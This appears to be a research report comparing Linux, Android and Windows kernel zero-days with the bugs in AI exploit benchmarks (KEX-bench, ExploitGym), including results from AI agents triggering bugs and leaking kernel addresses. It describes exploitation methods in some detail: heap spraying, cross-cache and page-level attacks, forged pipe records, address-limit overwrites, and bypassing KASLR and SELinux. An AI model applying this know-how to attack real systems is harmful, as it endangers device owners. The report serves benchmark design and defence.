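The first cut, to 12%, is deliberately cautious. It removes source files that an app certainly cannot reach and bugs described as requiring administrator-like powers. After the third cut, an AI agent tried to trigger each remaining bug from an installed app on a virtual Android device. More than 60% of its 114 failures were due to permission restrictions, and about 20% to kernel features that Android turns off. So most of the bugs that looked reachable from the source code were not reachable in practice.

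The 38 successes are a lower bound on the number of bugs that can be triggered, because a better agent could trigger some that this one missed. They exclude graphics drivers, because Shehada and Qian began with patches to Linux itself, and phone makers add hardware drivers as separate modules. An attacker on a real phone can use reachable bugs in either Linux or the drivers.

Ten of the 38 bugs already had published exploits, from kernelCTF and other sources. This fits Chung's estimate that about ten kernelCTF bugs are candidates for taking over an Android device, although the two groups of ten are not identical. The 38 cover all three mainline components in the RCAs, since they include Bad Epoll and bugs in Binder (CVE-2024-46740) and Unix sockets (CVE-2024-36972). A benchmark builder who wanted tasks closer to phone attacks could therefore select a small but useful set of public Linux bugs,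 without any vendor drivers.

A firmware update can change whether an app can reach a bug, even if the faulty code stays the same. The exploit for CVE-2022-22265 dates from early 2021, when any app on the affected Samsung phones could open the driver for the neural processing unit. Jin reports that Samsung's SELinux policy began to block this around mid-2021, months before Samsung patched the bug.

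Attackers can also go through another process to reach drivers that ordinary apps can't open. Jin and Lecigne, in *CVE-2024-44068*, found that the attackers were already running code in Android's privileged camera process when they exploited Samsung's image-scaling driver. Maar describes a similar route for the chain with the sound-system bug, which went through a system service to reach the kernel. An ordinary app therefore can't use every driver in the tally directly, so a benchmark that started all its driver tasks from one would make some of them harder than they were for the real attackers.

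### An nftables bug that attackers did use

Attackers have exploited netfilter, the part of the kernel that bounty hunters favoured, although the RCAs alone might suggest that they avoid it. They used CVE-2024-1086, a bug in netfilter's nf_tables component, after it was disclosed, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in May 2024.

Google's records omit the case because they leave out N-days. The zero for netfilter in the component table therefore covers only zero-days on the recorded platforms, where the Linux kernels are mainly those of phones. Stone wrote in the review of 2021 that the sheet had only one Linux zero-day since mid-2014, with Android counted separately. One case in more than seven years is too few to show how often each part of the kernel is attacked on servers.

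There is also a practical reason to expect more netfilter bugs among N-days. InfoconDB's *Clash, Burn, and Exploit* mentions that researchers reported several previously unknown nftables bugs after kernelCTF began, and the programme publishes the exploits it pays for. An attacker who gains an ordinary user's access to an unpatched server can adapt one of these exploits instead of finding a new bug. KernelCTF may therefore resemble N-day attacks on servers more closely than it resembles zero-day attacks on phones.

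A single bug cannot show how close that resemblance is. KEX-bench contains the neighbouring nf_tables bug CVE-2024-1085 but not CVE-2024-1086, and 40% of its Linux bugs are in netfilter. That share is clearly too high for phone zero-days, but it could be too high, too low or about right for attacks on servers. Finding out would require a list, sorted by component, of the Linux bugs that attackers exploited on servers, including N-days.

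## Comparing bug classes

The kernel bugs that attackers exploit and the bugs in benchmarks are in different parts of the kernel, but they are largely the same kinds of programming error. Use-after-free and its close relatives make up at least half of each collection. The two collections are less alike than this suggests, because bugs in the same class can involve different kinds of memory and require different work from an attacker.

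### The two tallies

The table sorts the 11 Linux and Android kernel bugs with root-cause analyses (RCAs) and the 20 Linux bugs in KEX-bench by class.

| Bug class | RCAs (11) | KEX-bench (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free, double free or reference-count error | 7 (64%) | 10 (50%) |
| Out-of-bounds write | 1 (9%) | 6 (30%) |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0 | 3 (15%) |
| Integer overflow | 1 (9%) | 1 (5%) |
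| Other information leak | 1 (9%) | 0 |
| Access-control error | 1 (9%) | 0 |

The RCA column is provisional because it relies mainly on the titles in the November 2025 copy of Stone's list. The first row combines three labels because all describe mistakes about whether memory is still in use. The KEX-bench column uses the CWE labels from Jang and colleagues, who classify nine bugs as use-after-free and one as double free. Counting tasks instead of bugs hardly changes the result, since 13 of the 25 Linux tasks (52%) fall in the first row.

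The total variation distance between the columns is 0.36, about half the 0.73 in the component comparison, which also had six rows. Most of the remaining difference comes from out-of-bounds errors, and four of KEX-bench's nine are in BPF code. Without the four BPF bugs, the first row would hold 10 of 16 benchmark bugs, or 63%, almost the same as in the RCAs. The match is this close partly by luck, because reclassifying one RCA bug would move nine percentage points from one row to another in that column.

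The list of analyses leaves out some use-after-frees. Stone describes one in the display driver of certain Samsung phones, CVE-2021-25370, and the CPU-timer bug from 2025 is another. Adding these two would bring the first row to 9 of 13 attack bugs (69%). In the review of 2025, Charrier and colleagues also name use-after-free as one of the main ways to attack operating-system kernels, though they give no figure for kernels alone.

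Different people assigned the labels, so some apparent differences may be differences in wording. One Windows bug, CVE-2022-21882, is in both sources. Project Zero calls it a type confusion, while Jang and colleagues label it the use of an untrusted pointer.

The table can also undercount race conditions. None of the 20 Linux bugs in KEX-bench is labelled a race, although Pu and colleagues classed 24 of their 100 kernelCTF bugs as races. Jang and colleagues may have picked few races, or they may have labelled each bug by its effect rather than its cause. Among the bugs exploited in the wild, CVE-2021-1905, in Qualcomm's graphics driver, counts as a use-after-free, but an attacker has to win a race to trigger it.

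### Heap objects and physical pages

The kernel manages memory at two levels. It divides physical memory into pages, usually four kilobytes each, and its heap cuts some of those pages into smaller pieces for individual objects. A use-after-free can happen at either level.

A leftover pointer to a freed heap object leads to a small record, and heap hardening makes it difficult for an attacker to put other data in its place. If the freed memory is a physical page, a device such as the graphics chip may still have access to the whole page after the kernel has reassigned it. The attacker then has to understand how the driver tracks shared memory, and defences that rearrange small heap objects may not help.

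The seven attack bugs in the first row include both kinds.

| Bug | What the kernel released | Kind of memory |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-2215 | Binder's record of a thread | Heap object |
| CVE-2021-0920 | A buffer for data sent between sockets | Heap object |
| CVE-2021-1048 | The record of an open file | Heap object |
| CVE-2021-1905 | Memory shared with an Adreno graphics chip, or the driver's record of it | Either |
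| CVE-2022-22265 | Memory in Samsung's driver for the neural processing unit | Unclear from the title |
| CVE-2023-4211 | Memory in the Mali graphics driver | Unclear from the title |
| CVE-2024-44068 | A page used by Samsung's image-scaling driver | Physical page |

The ten KEX-bench bugs are more uniform. Five are in netfilter, four in traffic control and one in the client for Windows-style file sharing. Judging by these components, all ten involve ordinary heap objects.

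How the split affects the match depends on the three uncertain bugs. If all three involve heap objects, heap use-after-frees make up 6 of the 11 attack bugs (55%), close to KEX-bench's 50%, and the distance stays at 0.36. If all three involve pages, the heap share falls to 3 of 11 (27%), and the distance rises to 0.59. In either case, KEX-bench has no counterpart to the page bug in Samsung's driver.

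Hawkes, who wrote Project Zero's analysis of CVE-2021-1905, had no exploit sample and could not tell whether the attackers had reused a released object in the traditional way or given the graphics chip access to arbitrary physical memory. Memory tagging is a hardware defence that marks each piece of memory and blocks access through a pointer with the wrong mark. Hawkes thought it would probably help against the first approach, but that the second needed more study.

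GitHub's *Corrupting memory without memory corruption* (2022) similarly argues that memory management mistakes in graphics drivers in general often can't be detected as memory corruption, and that existing mitigations may not stop them. By contrast, Stone was told that a build option that checks the kernel's linked lists was enough to break the primitive in the Binder exploit. That option protects only those lists, so it would not stop a graphics chip from writing to a page it should no longer be able to reach.

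Bugs in different classes can also involve the same kind of memory. In at least three of the 11 attack bugs (CVE-2021-1905, CVE-2024-44068 and CVE-2022-22706), a driver mishandles pages or memory shared with hardware. The last of these, the Mali bug in the access-control row, gives an attacker write access to pages that should be read-only, without releasing anything. An agent that understands how these drivers share memory would have an advantage on all three, even though they fall under two classes.

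Two out-of-bounds writes can also differ greatly in how hard they are to exploit on a device with memory tagging. Some damage a neighbouring object, while others stay inside the object where they start. Project Zero's analysis of CVE-2022-32917, an Apple kernel bug, describes a write past the end of an array into the rest of the same object. Memory tagging that gives each object a single tag would miss it. For CVE-2023-33106, an out-of-bounds write in the Adreno driver, the analyst expected tagging to prevent the exploit.

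### Why figures for all products mislead

When Project Zero released the tracking sheet in 2019, it reported that memory corruption was the root cause of 68% of the listed bugs. Charrier and colleagues put the share at roughly 35% for the 90 zero-days of 2025. These widely quoted figures are not specific to kernels, and most of the gap between them could come from the different products they cover.

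Of the zero-days in the review of 2025, 48% were in business products, where attackers often used command injection (getting a program to run the attacker's text as a command) or a flaw in the login checks. Neither attack requires memory corruption. Business products make up a smaller share of the sheet.

The share of memory-corruption bugs depends partly on which products are in the count. In the review of 2021, Stone counted 39 memory-corruption bugs among 58 zero-days, or 67%. Of those 39 bugs, 13 were in Chrome, and browsers accounted for 25 of the 58 zero-days. By 2025, browsers had fallen below 10% of the total. A change like this would lower the share of memory corruption even if every kernel exploit stayed the same.

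The drop in memory corruption's share from 68% to 35% is no evidence that kernel attackers have moved away from it, because the product mix could explain the drop. Thirty-five percent of the 90 zero-days is about 32 bugs. If all 32 were among the 47 zero-days in end-user products, memory corruption would account for about two-thirds of that group, as it did of the 2021 total. The share would be lower if any of the 32 were in business products.

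All 20 Linux bugs in KEX-bench have memory-safety labels. Of the 11 kernel RCAs, nine (82%) are in the first four rows of the class table, which cover memory-safety errors and the integer overflow. KEX-bench's share is 18 percentage points above the share for these kernel cases and 65 points above the 35% figure for all products. Using the all-product figure as the reference would therefore make KEX-bench look badly unbalanced.

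The yearly reviews do not give a full count of kernel bugs by class, but Stone's review of 2021 gives the class of four Windows and Apple bugs in kernel code: a type confusion, a use-after-free, an out-of-bounds read and an integer overflow. The last two are in Apple's display driver, which is part of the kernel only on the iPhone 11 and earlier. A fifth bug, in Apple's message-passing code, closely resembles a type confusion from 2020.

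The RCAs also suggest that kernels differ. Project Zero gives a bug class for nine of the Windows and Apple kernel bugs on its list:

- Four are buffer overflows.
- Three are type confusions, if CVE-2021-1732 follows Stone's label instead of the analyst's "flag setting out of sync".
- One is the use of a variable that the kernel never set.
- One is an information leak.

None of these bugs is labelled a use-after-free, compared with seven of the 11 Linux and Android bugs in the combined row. So two sets of kernel bugs don't necessarily agree the way KEX-bench and the Android attacks do. But the comparison between kernels is only suggestive, because Project Zero warned that the chance of detecting an exploit probably differs a lot between platforms.

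Because of these differences, an average for all kernels would also be a poor reference for a Linux benchmark. Adding the nine Windows and Apple bugs to the 11 Linux and Android ones would lower the use-after-free share from 64% to 35%, even though the Linux attacks had not changed.

### Leaks and logic flaws

On kernelCTF, a bug that only reveals information earns nothing by itself, and players may not need one because Google can supply the kernel's address. Real attackers may need another bug to find the address, and that bug counts as a separate zero-day in the records.

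The Samsung chain that Stone analysed has three bugs: one that gives access to files through the clipboard service, one that leaks kernel information through a log, and the use-after-free in the display driver. The RCA list covers only the first two, so the chain appears in the kernel tally only as an information leak, although the attackers used the display-driver bug to gain higher privileges. According to Project Zero, an iPhone chain from 2020 also used one kernel bug to leak memory and another to gain privileges.

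KEX-bench covers part of this gap, because nine of its 25 Linux tasks require the agent to find the kernel's randomised address. Only three of the nine start from an out-of-bounds read. In the others, the agent has to get the address through another memory error, such as a use-after-free. Jang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved six of the nine without being given an example program that triggers the bug. This is evidence that the model can leak kernel addresses, but it doesn't show whether an agent would notice that a phone maker's log exposes kernel information.

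Google's bounty does not exclude logic flaws, but its mitigation target favours memory corruption. K-Repro and syzbot depend on crashes. A logic flaw may involve neither memory corruption nor a crash. For example, the kernel can keep running normally while an attacker uses the Mali bug.

The success checks in KEX-bench also limit which bugs are suitable. For its heap tasks, Jang and colleagues place random values in the kernel heap and check whether the agent has read or overwritten them. The other Linux tasks require the agent to obtain the kernel's address or control which instruction runs next. The Mali bug does not directly provide any of these, so an agent could gain a powerful capability from it and still fail a check designed for heap errors.

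Logic flaws outside the kernel can matter too. According to Project Zero's analysis of the clipboard bug, the attackers used it at four points in the Samsung chain, including to open the display driver. The bug was that the clipboard service did not check who was making a request. A kernel benchmark that starts with the driver already open skips this step, which is reasonable for a test of kernel skill, but a success then covers less of the attack.

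Two of the 11 attack bugs (18%) belong to classes that are missing from KEX-bench's Linux half. Adding a few tasks on leaks and access control would correct this. Each task would need its own success check, such as whether the agent can change a file it is only allowed to read.

### What a match on bug class can support

Attackers exploit use-after-free bugs in the Linux kernel, and an agent that can't handle them would lack a skill relevant to many real exploits. The match in bug classes therefore counters one possible objection to these benchmarks, that they train and test agents on types of error that attackers rarely use.

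The collections may agree partly because attack analysts and bounty hunters look for the same patterns, in which case both could miss the same kinds of bug. Stone asked whether the recorded attacks resemble known bugs because those are the ones defenders know how to detect. Research can add to this effect by following up familiar patterns. Project Zero's *CVE-2019-2215* describes a manual search for the Binder bug's mistake in 214 of the 236 kernel files that call a particular function. The variant it lists is another use-after-free, introduced by the patch for the Binder bug.

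Even a real match in bug class does not justify applying a success rate from one component to another. KEX-bench and the RCAs share no component, so no combination of class and component appears in both. Measuring how much of an agent's skill with use-after-frees in netfilter transfers to a graphics driver would require tasks in a graphics driver.

A bug's class is also a poor guide to its difficulty. K-Repro did much worse on race conditions than on other bugs. Many races end in a use-after-free, so a benchmark could have exactly the same share of use-after-frees as the bugs attackers exploit and still be much easier because it has fewer races. Benchmark builders could reduce this problem by recording each bug's cause and the kind of memory involved, and reporting success rates separately for each.

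## Comparing exploitation methods

An attacker can often use the same bug to take control of the kernel in several ways. Researchers have documented more than a hundred public Linux kernel exploits well enough to count their techniques, but only a handful of kernel exploits from real attacks have a published method. Those few belong to the same broad families as the public ones. They also include techniques new to the analysts, and they had to get past phone defences that Google's bounty targets don't have.

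### Families of technique

To exploit a heap error, an attacker has to place something useful in the damaged memory or next to it. The kernel's heap consists of caches, each of which holds objects of one size or one type. In a use-after-free, the attacker makes the kernel create many objects with suitable contents, hoping that one lands in the freed slot, which researchers call heap spraying. With an out-of-bounds write, the attacker tries to get a valuable object into the slot beside the one that overflows.

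Kernel developers have made spraying harder by keeping different kinds of object in different caches. Cross-cache techniques get around this. When every slot in a page of memory is free, the kernel can take the page back and give it to another cache. A leftover pointer into that page then points to a different kind of object.

Page-level attacks target whole pages of memory instead of single objects. In some, the attacker keeps access to a page, for example through a graphics chip, after the kernel has reassigned it. In others, the attacker changes the page tables, which record what memory each program may use and whether it may write there.

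Exploits also differ in how they use the access they gain. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker overwrites a stored function address so that the kernel jumps to a location the attacker chose. Current kernels block code from running in ordinary data memory, so attackers usually chain short fragments of the kernel's own code, a technique called return-oriented programming (ROP). A data-only attack changes a value that the kernel trusts, such as the user ID in a process's credentials, without redirecting the flow of instructions.

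The distinction matters because control-flow integrity can stop many hijacks but not data-only attacks. This defence checks whether a jump leads to a permitted function, and a data-only attack does not redirect any jumps.

### What 121 public exploits use

The largest count of these techniques is in Hu and colleagues' survey of 121 exploits from 2015 onwards. The exploits come from kernelCTF, the hacking contest Pwn2Own, conferences, academic papers and researchers' blogs. The survey identifies 64 attack vectors, each a way of getting through part of one of three exploit phases (corruption, primitive and goal).

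The researchers then matched the vectors against 51 defences and found none for 23 of the vectors. Six of these are in the first phase, ten in the second and seven in the third.

The following ten vectors each appear in more than 20 exploits. An exploit usually combines several, so the shares add up to far more than 100%.

| Phase | Vector | Exploits | Share of 121 | Any defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
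| Corruption | Freeing an object that another pointer still refers to | 21 | 17% | No |
| Primitive | Overwriting a sensitive field in a heap object | 73 | 60% | Yes |
| Primitive | Arranging objects within one cache | 68 | 56% | Yes |
| Primitive | Overwriting a function's address in a heap object | 48 | 40% | No |
| Primitive | Reading sensitive data from a heap object | 33 | 27% | No |
| Primitive | Arranging objects across caches | 22 | 18% | Yes |
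| Goal | Hijacking control flow in general | 70 | 58% | Yes |
| Goal | Moving the kernel's stack to memory the attacker controls | 39 | 32% | Yes |
| Goal | Running fragments of kernel code (ROP) | 33 | 27% | Yes |
| Goal | Making the kernel start a program of the attacker's choice as administrator | 24 | 20% | Yes |

A defence may still stop an exploit that uses a vector marked "No" in the last column. For example, no defence in the survey prevents an attacker from overwriting a function address stored in the heap, but control-flow integrity may catch the jump that follows.

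These figures come from the survey's tables, which disagree with its text in two places. The text counts eight vectors used in more than 20 exploits, while the tables show ten. The text also counts 39 exploits that arrange objects within one cache, while the table shows 68. Using 39 instead of 68 would make cross-cache techniques a little over half as common as techniques within one cache, rather than about a third as common. The shares need a recount from the researchers' public dataset before they can serve as a reference.

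The survey consistently counts 70 exploits that hijack control flow. Only six of them can get past the three control-flow integrity schemes it covers according to its table, or four according to its diagram. The others would fail on a kernel with such a scheme unless their developers changed the method.

Data-only techniques are less common but not rare. Besides the 24 exploits that make the kernel start a program, 12 overwrite a process's credentials, four change the page tables and four overwrite sensitive files. Page-table attacks can also weaken control-flow integrity, because that defence assumes that the kernel's code stays unchanged, and an attacker who controls the page tables can make the code writable.

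The survey is the best available stand-in for the methods of kernelCTF players, but some of its exploits are much older than the programme and predate many current defences, and a few target Android. If players have moved towards data-only techniques as control-flow integrity spread, an average since 2015 would overstate how often they hijack control flow now. Sorting the dataset by year and source would show whether this shift happened.

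### A chain against Samsung phones

Jenkins's analysis of the Samsung chain from December 2022 is the most detailed public account of a recent Android kernel exploit from a real attack. The chain's last stage combines the sound-system bug, CVE-2023-0266, with CVE-2023-26083 in the Mali driver.

By that stage, the attackers were already running code in Android's central system process. They had gained higher privileges outside the kernel through a third bug, CVE-2022-22706, which is also in the Mali driver. A tally by component counts this as a kernel bug because the driver is kernel code, even though the bug helped the attackers take over other software before they attacked the kernel itself.

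The sound bug dates from 2017, when developers moved a lock in the code for 64-bit programs and overlooked the duplicate code for 32-bit ones. The missing lock caused a race that led to a use-after-free. A mainline change in March 2021 happened to fix the half of the bug that the attackers later used, but nobody recognised it as a security fix, so it didn't reach Android's kernel.

The attackers filled the freed memory using the Mali graphics driver, which is unrelated to the sound bug. A feature of the driver let them place data of any size in the kernel's heap and free it whenever they chose. Jenkins notes that Android's security policy and system settings block some other ways of spraying the heap, which makes this one especially useful on phones.

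The Mali driver also had a performance-tracing feature that was open to unprivileged programs and labelled its records with real kernel addresses. The attackers could use it to place 16 bytes of their own data at a known address and defeat KASLR.

The attackers could then have hijacked control flow directly, because the freed sound object contains the address of a function that the kernel calls. Instead, they kept the intended function and changed the data it worked on, so it wrote their values to an address they chose. Jenkins doesn't say why. If the target phones had control-flow integrity, keeping the intended function would have avoided its check.

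However, the exploit is not purely data-only, because the attackers later replaced a shared-memory device's function table with a forged one. The forged table contained genuine kernel functions, but two of them came from unrelated code and misinterpreted the device's data, which gave the attackers reliable read and write access to kernel memory. In the survey's terms, they overwrote a function table in the kernel's fixed data, a vector the survey lists for only three of the 121 exploits.

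The older Samsung chain also used the Mali driver, in a technique that leaked information through a kernel log. Stone's *CVE-2021-25369* classifies that leak as a design flaw and includes a short demonstration that triggers a kernel warning through the Mali driver to put useful information in the log. A benchmark could copy the sound bug into a virtual machine without a graphics chip, but the agent would have to find another way to spray the heap.

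### How much the root-cause analyses reveal

Neither bug in the last stage of that chain has a root-cause analysis (RCA). Eleven Linux and Android kernel bugs do have one. In a provisional count, four of those analyses discuss how attackers exploited the bug, three don't, and four remain unsorted.

| Information on the method | Bugs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Description by analysts who had the exploit | CVE-2021-0920, CVE-2023-33107 | 2 |
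| Hypothesis without the exploit | CVE-2019-2215, CVE-2021-1905 | 2 |
| None | CVE-2021-1048, CVE-2022-22706, CVE-2023-33106 | 3 |
| Not yet sorted | CVE-2021-25369, CVE-2022-22265, CVE-2023-4211, CVE-2024-44068 | 4 |

The gaps have different causes. Horn had no exploit sample for CVE-2021-1048 or for the Mali analysis. Google Project Zero's *CVE-2023-33106*, the entry for an out-of-bounds write in the Adreno driver, has only "N/A" for strategy and flow.

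The fullest description is of CVE-2021-0920, the bug in Unix sockets. According to the Project Zero analysis, a race leaves the attacker with a freed network buffer. The exploit gets the kernel to reuse part of that memory for a list of open files, which reveals kernel addresses. It then gains control of an entire page and places forged pipe records there (a pipe passes data between programs). The kernel trusts the memory addresses in those records, so the attacker can use them to read and write kernel memory. The exploit combines spraying, page reuse and changed data, and the description includes no control-flow hijack.

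CVE-2023-33107, an integer overflow in the Adreno driver, leads to a page-level attack. Sevens and Horn explain that the kernel frees pages of memory while the graphics chip can still read and write them. The exploit waits for the kernel to reuse a page for its records of running processes, then changes the address limit in one of those records. The kernel uses this limit to decide which addresses it will access on a process's behalf, so a process with a raised limit can reach the kernel's own memory. Sevens and Horn had the attackers' exploit, but the detailed sequence follows a demonstration program that Horn wrote, so some steps may differ from the attack.

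Project Zero analysed the Binder bug, CVE-2019-2215, using written descriptions of which defences hindered the exploit. The most likely explanation was that the attackers corrupted a linked list and used it to overwrite the address limit. Hawkes could not choose between two possible methods for CVE-2021-1905, so that bug can't count towards either.

With the Samsung chain, this leaves four cases for which there is at least a probable method.

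| Case | Evidence | Contents of the freed memory | Final step described |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-0266 with CVE-2023-26083 | Exploit sample | Data placed through the Mali driver | Genuine functions in a forged table |
| CVE-2021-0920 | Exploit sample | A list of open files, then a whole page of forged records | Forged pipe records |
| CVE-2023-33107 | Exploit sample and the analysts' own version | Records of running processes | A changed address limit |
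| CVE-2019-2215 | Written descriptions | Not known | Probably a changed address limit |

All four exploits gain read and write access to kernel memory, and none is known to have run code fragments of the attacker's choosing. Among the public exploits, 58% hijack control flow. If the four cases were a random sample from a population with that share, there would be about a 3% chance that none of them did so. But they aren't a random sample, and the result depends on whether the Samsung chain's forged function table counts as a hijack. If it does, one of the four is a hijack, and the chance of seeing one or none is about 20%. The possible difference is worth investigating, but four cases are too few to establish it.

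KEX-bench's heap tasks are closer to what these attackers did than its tasks on controlling the next instruction are. If the pattern holds in more cases, the heap tasks would also be more representative of attacks in general. ExploitGym avoids this issue because it lets the agent choose the method.

### Can public exploits stand in for private ones?

Hu and colleagues leave out exploits by governments and criminals because, they say, public researchers have already revealed many of the same methods. They support this with a single example, a 2021 Project Zero series on a watering-hole attack, in which attackers infect people who visit a compromised website.

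The RCAs allow a more direct test, because Stone's template has a field for whether the exploit method was already known. For two 2019 kernel bugs on other systems, one in iOS and one in Windows, the analysts answered yes. For the Binder bug they answered "Probably", adding that the method was a known one if the hypothesis is right. These answers support Hu and colleagues.

The two best-documented Android cases give less support. For CVE-2021-0920, Project Zero reported no known cases of the same exploit flow. Jenkins described the Samsung chain's use of the Mali driver as a new way to spray the heap, though he noted that similar techniques were uncommon but not unheard of.

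Whether such cases count against the argument depends on how finely one divides the methods. An exploit flow is a sequence of techniques, so a new flow can consist largely of known ones. For example, the CVE-2021-0920 exploit forges pipe records, and seven public exploits in the survey overwrite the same kind of record. The Samsung chain's steps also fit existing categories, even though the Mali technique was new. Someone listing broad families of methods would miss little by studying only public exploits, but a defender trying to block particular techniques could miss the one the attackers relied on.

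Even some broad categories fit phone attacks poorly. The closest vector to the Adreno exploit may be the one in which memory that a program controls overlaps with memory from a freed heap object. Only three public exploits use this vector, and they start by freeing kernel objects, which the program's memory then replaces. In the Adreno exploit, the graphics chip keeps its access to a page while kernel objects move into it. Someone classifying the exploit could instead put its final step under "overwriting a sensitive field in a heap object", the most common vector, but that would hide the part of the method that is specific to graphics drivers.

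The exclusion also affects the ratings of defences. Hu and colleagues rate 20 of the 51 defences as effective because no exploit in their collection bypassed them, but they acknowledge that unpublished exploits may exist. None of the four attack cases shows that any of those 20 failed, so the ratings do not yet need to change.

A bigger problem for phones is that the survey leaves out some defences attackers faced. Jin reports that the exploit for CVE-2021-0920 got past Samsung's Real-time Kernel Protection (RKP), which runs in a separate layer beneath the kernel and guards parts of it. Hu and colleagues excluded RKP because they considered such vendor-specific mechanisms too rarely used in production. That is reasonable for a study of desktop and server Linux, but Samsung phones are among the main targets in the attack records.

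Attackers are not always ahead of public researchers, either. An option that checks linked lists for corruption was apparently enough to break the Binder exploit, but all ten public exploits in the survey that overwrite linked-list pointers can bypass it. When Project Zero publishes an attacker's method, public researchers can adopt it. The exclusion argument therefore becomes more accurate for older attacks, while the newest private techniques remain the least likely to appear in a public collection.

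### What attackers need and bounty hunters don't

Some differences in method may arise because a kernelCTF player has to exploit a known kernel build, whereas an attacker has to succeed on other people's phones, preferably without being noticed.

Players and attackers both care about reliability. A player whose exploit crashes the machine may lose a bonus or have to try again, while an attacker whose exploit crashes a phone can leave evidence behind. Google's analysts usually have the exploit itself, but for the 2024 exploit against Qualcomm's signal-processor driver, Jenkins had to reconstruct a possible strategy from the crash logs it left.

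The attackers behind the Samsung chain reduced this risk by using their first method of writing to kernel memory only until they had built a dependable replacement. The first method often missed because it depended on winning a race and filling the right slot. They aimed an early write at the text that holds the kernel's name and version, which any program can read, so the exploit could check whether the write had worked. An agent has less reason to build in such checks if the benchmark counts only captured flags, unless the task repeats the exploit many times.

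Covering many phone models takes extra work. Jenkins found that the forged function table in the Samsung chain varied from device to device. Black Hat's *Monitoring Surveillance Vendors* (2022) reports that the exploit for CVE-2021-0920 had two major versions for phones from a single manufacturer, one for early devices and one for more recent ones. It calls this the most complicated Android kernel exploit found in real attacks in 2021.

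Even phones of the same brand can need separate exploits. Stone explains that Samsung used Qualcomm chips in phones for the United States, China and a few other countries, and its own Exynos chips in most other places. A kernelCTF exploit may also need changes for a second target, but the player can test it in advance on each target's published build.

The Mali driver gave the attackers a powerful way to fill the heap and a source of kernel addresses, but using it limited the exploit to phones with that driver. The sound bug itself could have worked on phones with other graphics chips. An attacker mainly targeting Samsung's Exynos phones might accept this limit, but one targeting the whole Android market would need a second technique.

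The bounty rules do not account for stealth, and they require players to publish their work. The Black Hat slides show an attack that began with a one-time link. If such a link stops working after the target opens it, researchers who try it later get nothing. The CVE-2021-0920 exploit also repairs kernel structures while it runs, which presumably helps keep the phone from crashing. The exploit's analyst suggested that defenders look for programs that create many discarded objects while tying their threads to particular processor cores. An attacker may avoid a method that produces such signs, even if it works every time.

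Phones also have defences that limit what an attacker can do with administrator rights. On Android, the SELinux policy can still restrict a process that has them. GitHub's *The Android kernel mitigations obstacle race* (2022) presents a public exploit that starts from an ordinary app's sandbox on a Samsung Galaxy Z Flip 3. It exploits a use-after-free in Qualcomm's graphics driver to gain administrator rights, then disables SELinux. KernelCTF exploits only have to read the flag, so they don't need to disable SELinux.

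Phones are easier targets in at least one respect. Linux developers removed the mechanism behind the address limit in version 5.10, according to Hu and colleagues. The fix that Sevens and Horn link for the Adreno bug is for a 4.19 kernel, and the Samsung exploit that Stone analysed targeted 4.14. KernelCTF's LTS target was already on 6.1 or later, so a player with the same bug and the same access to freed pages would have had to change something other than the address limit.

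Some heap defences were also less common on phones. The Project Zero analysis of CVE-2021-0920 recommends that Android require the option that shuffles free slots within a cache. The benefit might have been small, because nearly all the public exploits that arrange objects within one cache can bypass it. Scattering objects across random caches would probably have helped more.

### Separating the phone from the attacker

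The public survey's exploits are mostly for desktop and server Linux, while the recorded attacks were on phones. The survey's exploits also came from friendly researchers, while those used in the attacks came from spyware companies and other attackers. Either difference could explain why control-flow hijacking is common in the survey and hard to find in the four attack cases.

Hu and colleagues cite a study that could help to separate the two. In *Defects-in-Depth* (2024), Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues analysed ten defences and 26 public exploits for Android kernel bugs that already had patches. According to the survey, they found that these defences work better on some Android devices than on others. A method that fails on one phone may therefore work on another with the same bug.

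Researchers could sort those 26 exploits into the survey's vectors and make two comparisons. Comparing public Android exploits with public exploits for other Linux systems would show the effect of the platform, since friendly researchers wrote both sets. They could then measure the effect of the attacker by comparing the public Android exploits with Android exploits from real attacks, since both sets target phones. If the public Android exploits also avoided control-flow hijacking, phone defences would be the more likely explanation, and an agent tested on a realistic phone kernel might adopt similar methods without any examples from real attacks.

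Researchers would first have to remove any of the 26 exploits that also appear in the survey, because both collections draw on public Android work. The comparison between attackers would also remain weak with only four cases, and there is no comparable set of documented server attacks. The netfilter bug CVE-2024-1086 would be a natural place to start if investigators published the exploits that attackers used, not only the fact that they used the bug.

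## Windows kernel zero-days and the platforms AI benchmarks cover

Nearly all the benchmark tasks discussed so far run on Linux, but attackers also exploit the kernels of Windows and Apple's systems. In 2025, Microsoft patched about 16 Windows kernel bugs that attackers were already exploiting, while Google counted 15 zero-days across all parts of all mobile operating systems. Two benchmarks from 2026 have begun to cover Windows, but Apple's kernels and the hardware drivers in Android phones are still not covered.

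### How the recorded attacks divide by platform

A provisional count of the titles in the November 2025 copy of Stone's list gives 23 root-cause analyses (RCAs) of kernel bugs, of which 11 cover Linux or Android, seven cover Windows and five cover Apple's kernels. Including the two Windows font-driver bugs described earlier would raise the Windows count to nine and the total to 25.

| Collection | Linux or Android | Windows | Apple |
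|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel bugs with RCAs | 11 (44%) | 9 (36%) | 5 (20%) |
| ExploitGym kernel tasks | 193 | 0 | 0 |
| K-Repro's kernelCTF bugs | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| KEX-bench bugs | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The RCAs probably understate Windows' current share, because hardly any of them cover bugs from after 2023. SecurityWeek's *Google* reports that 25 of the 90 zero-days in Google's review of 2025 were in Microsoft products, followed by 11 in Google's and eight in Apple's. But Microsoft's 25 include bugs in products such as SharePoint, and the review does not give the number in the Windows kernel.

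Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday and the Enduring Challenge of Windows' Backwards Compatibility* (2026), a month-by-month account of Microsoft's patches, also counts 25 exploited Microsoft zero-days in 2025. By a rough count, 16 of them (64%) are in code that runs in the kernel.

| Kernel component | Exploited zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| File-system drivers (NTFS and FastFAT) | 4 |
| Hyper-V's kernel integration, part of Microsoft's virtualisation software | 3 |
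| Common Log File System (CLFS) | 3 |
| Socket driver (afd.sys) | 2 |
| Graphical interface (win32k) | 1 |
| Cloud Files driver | 1 |
| Fax modem driver | 1 |
| Core kernel | 1 |

This tally is provisional, and the file-system figure is partly inferred. Microsoft patched six exploited bugs in March 2025. CyberScoop (2025) reports that one was in win32k and one was in the Microsoft Management Console, a tool that runs outside the kernel. Rapid7 describes most of the six as file-system bugs, so the table lists the other four in that group.

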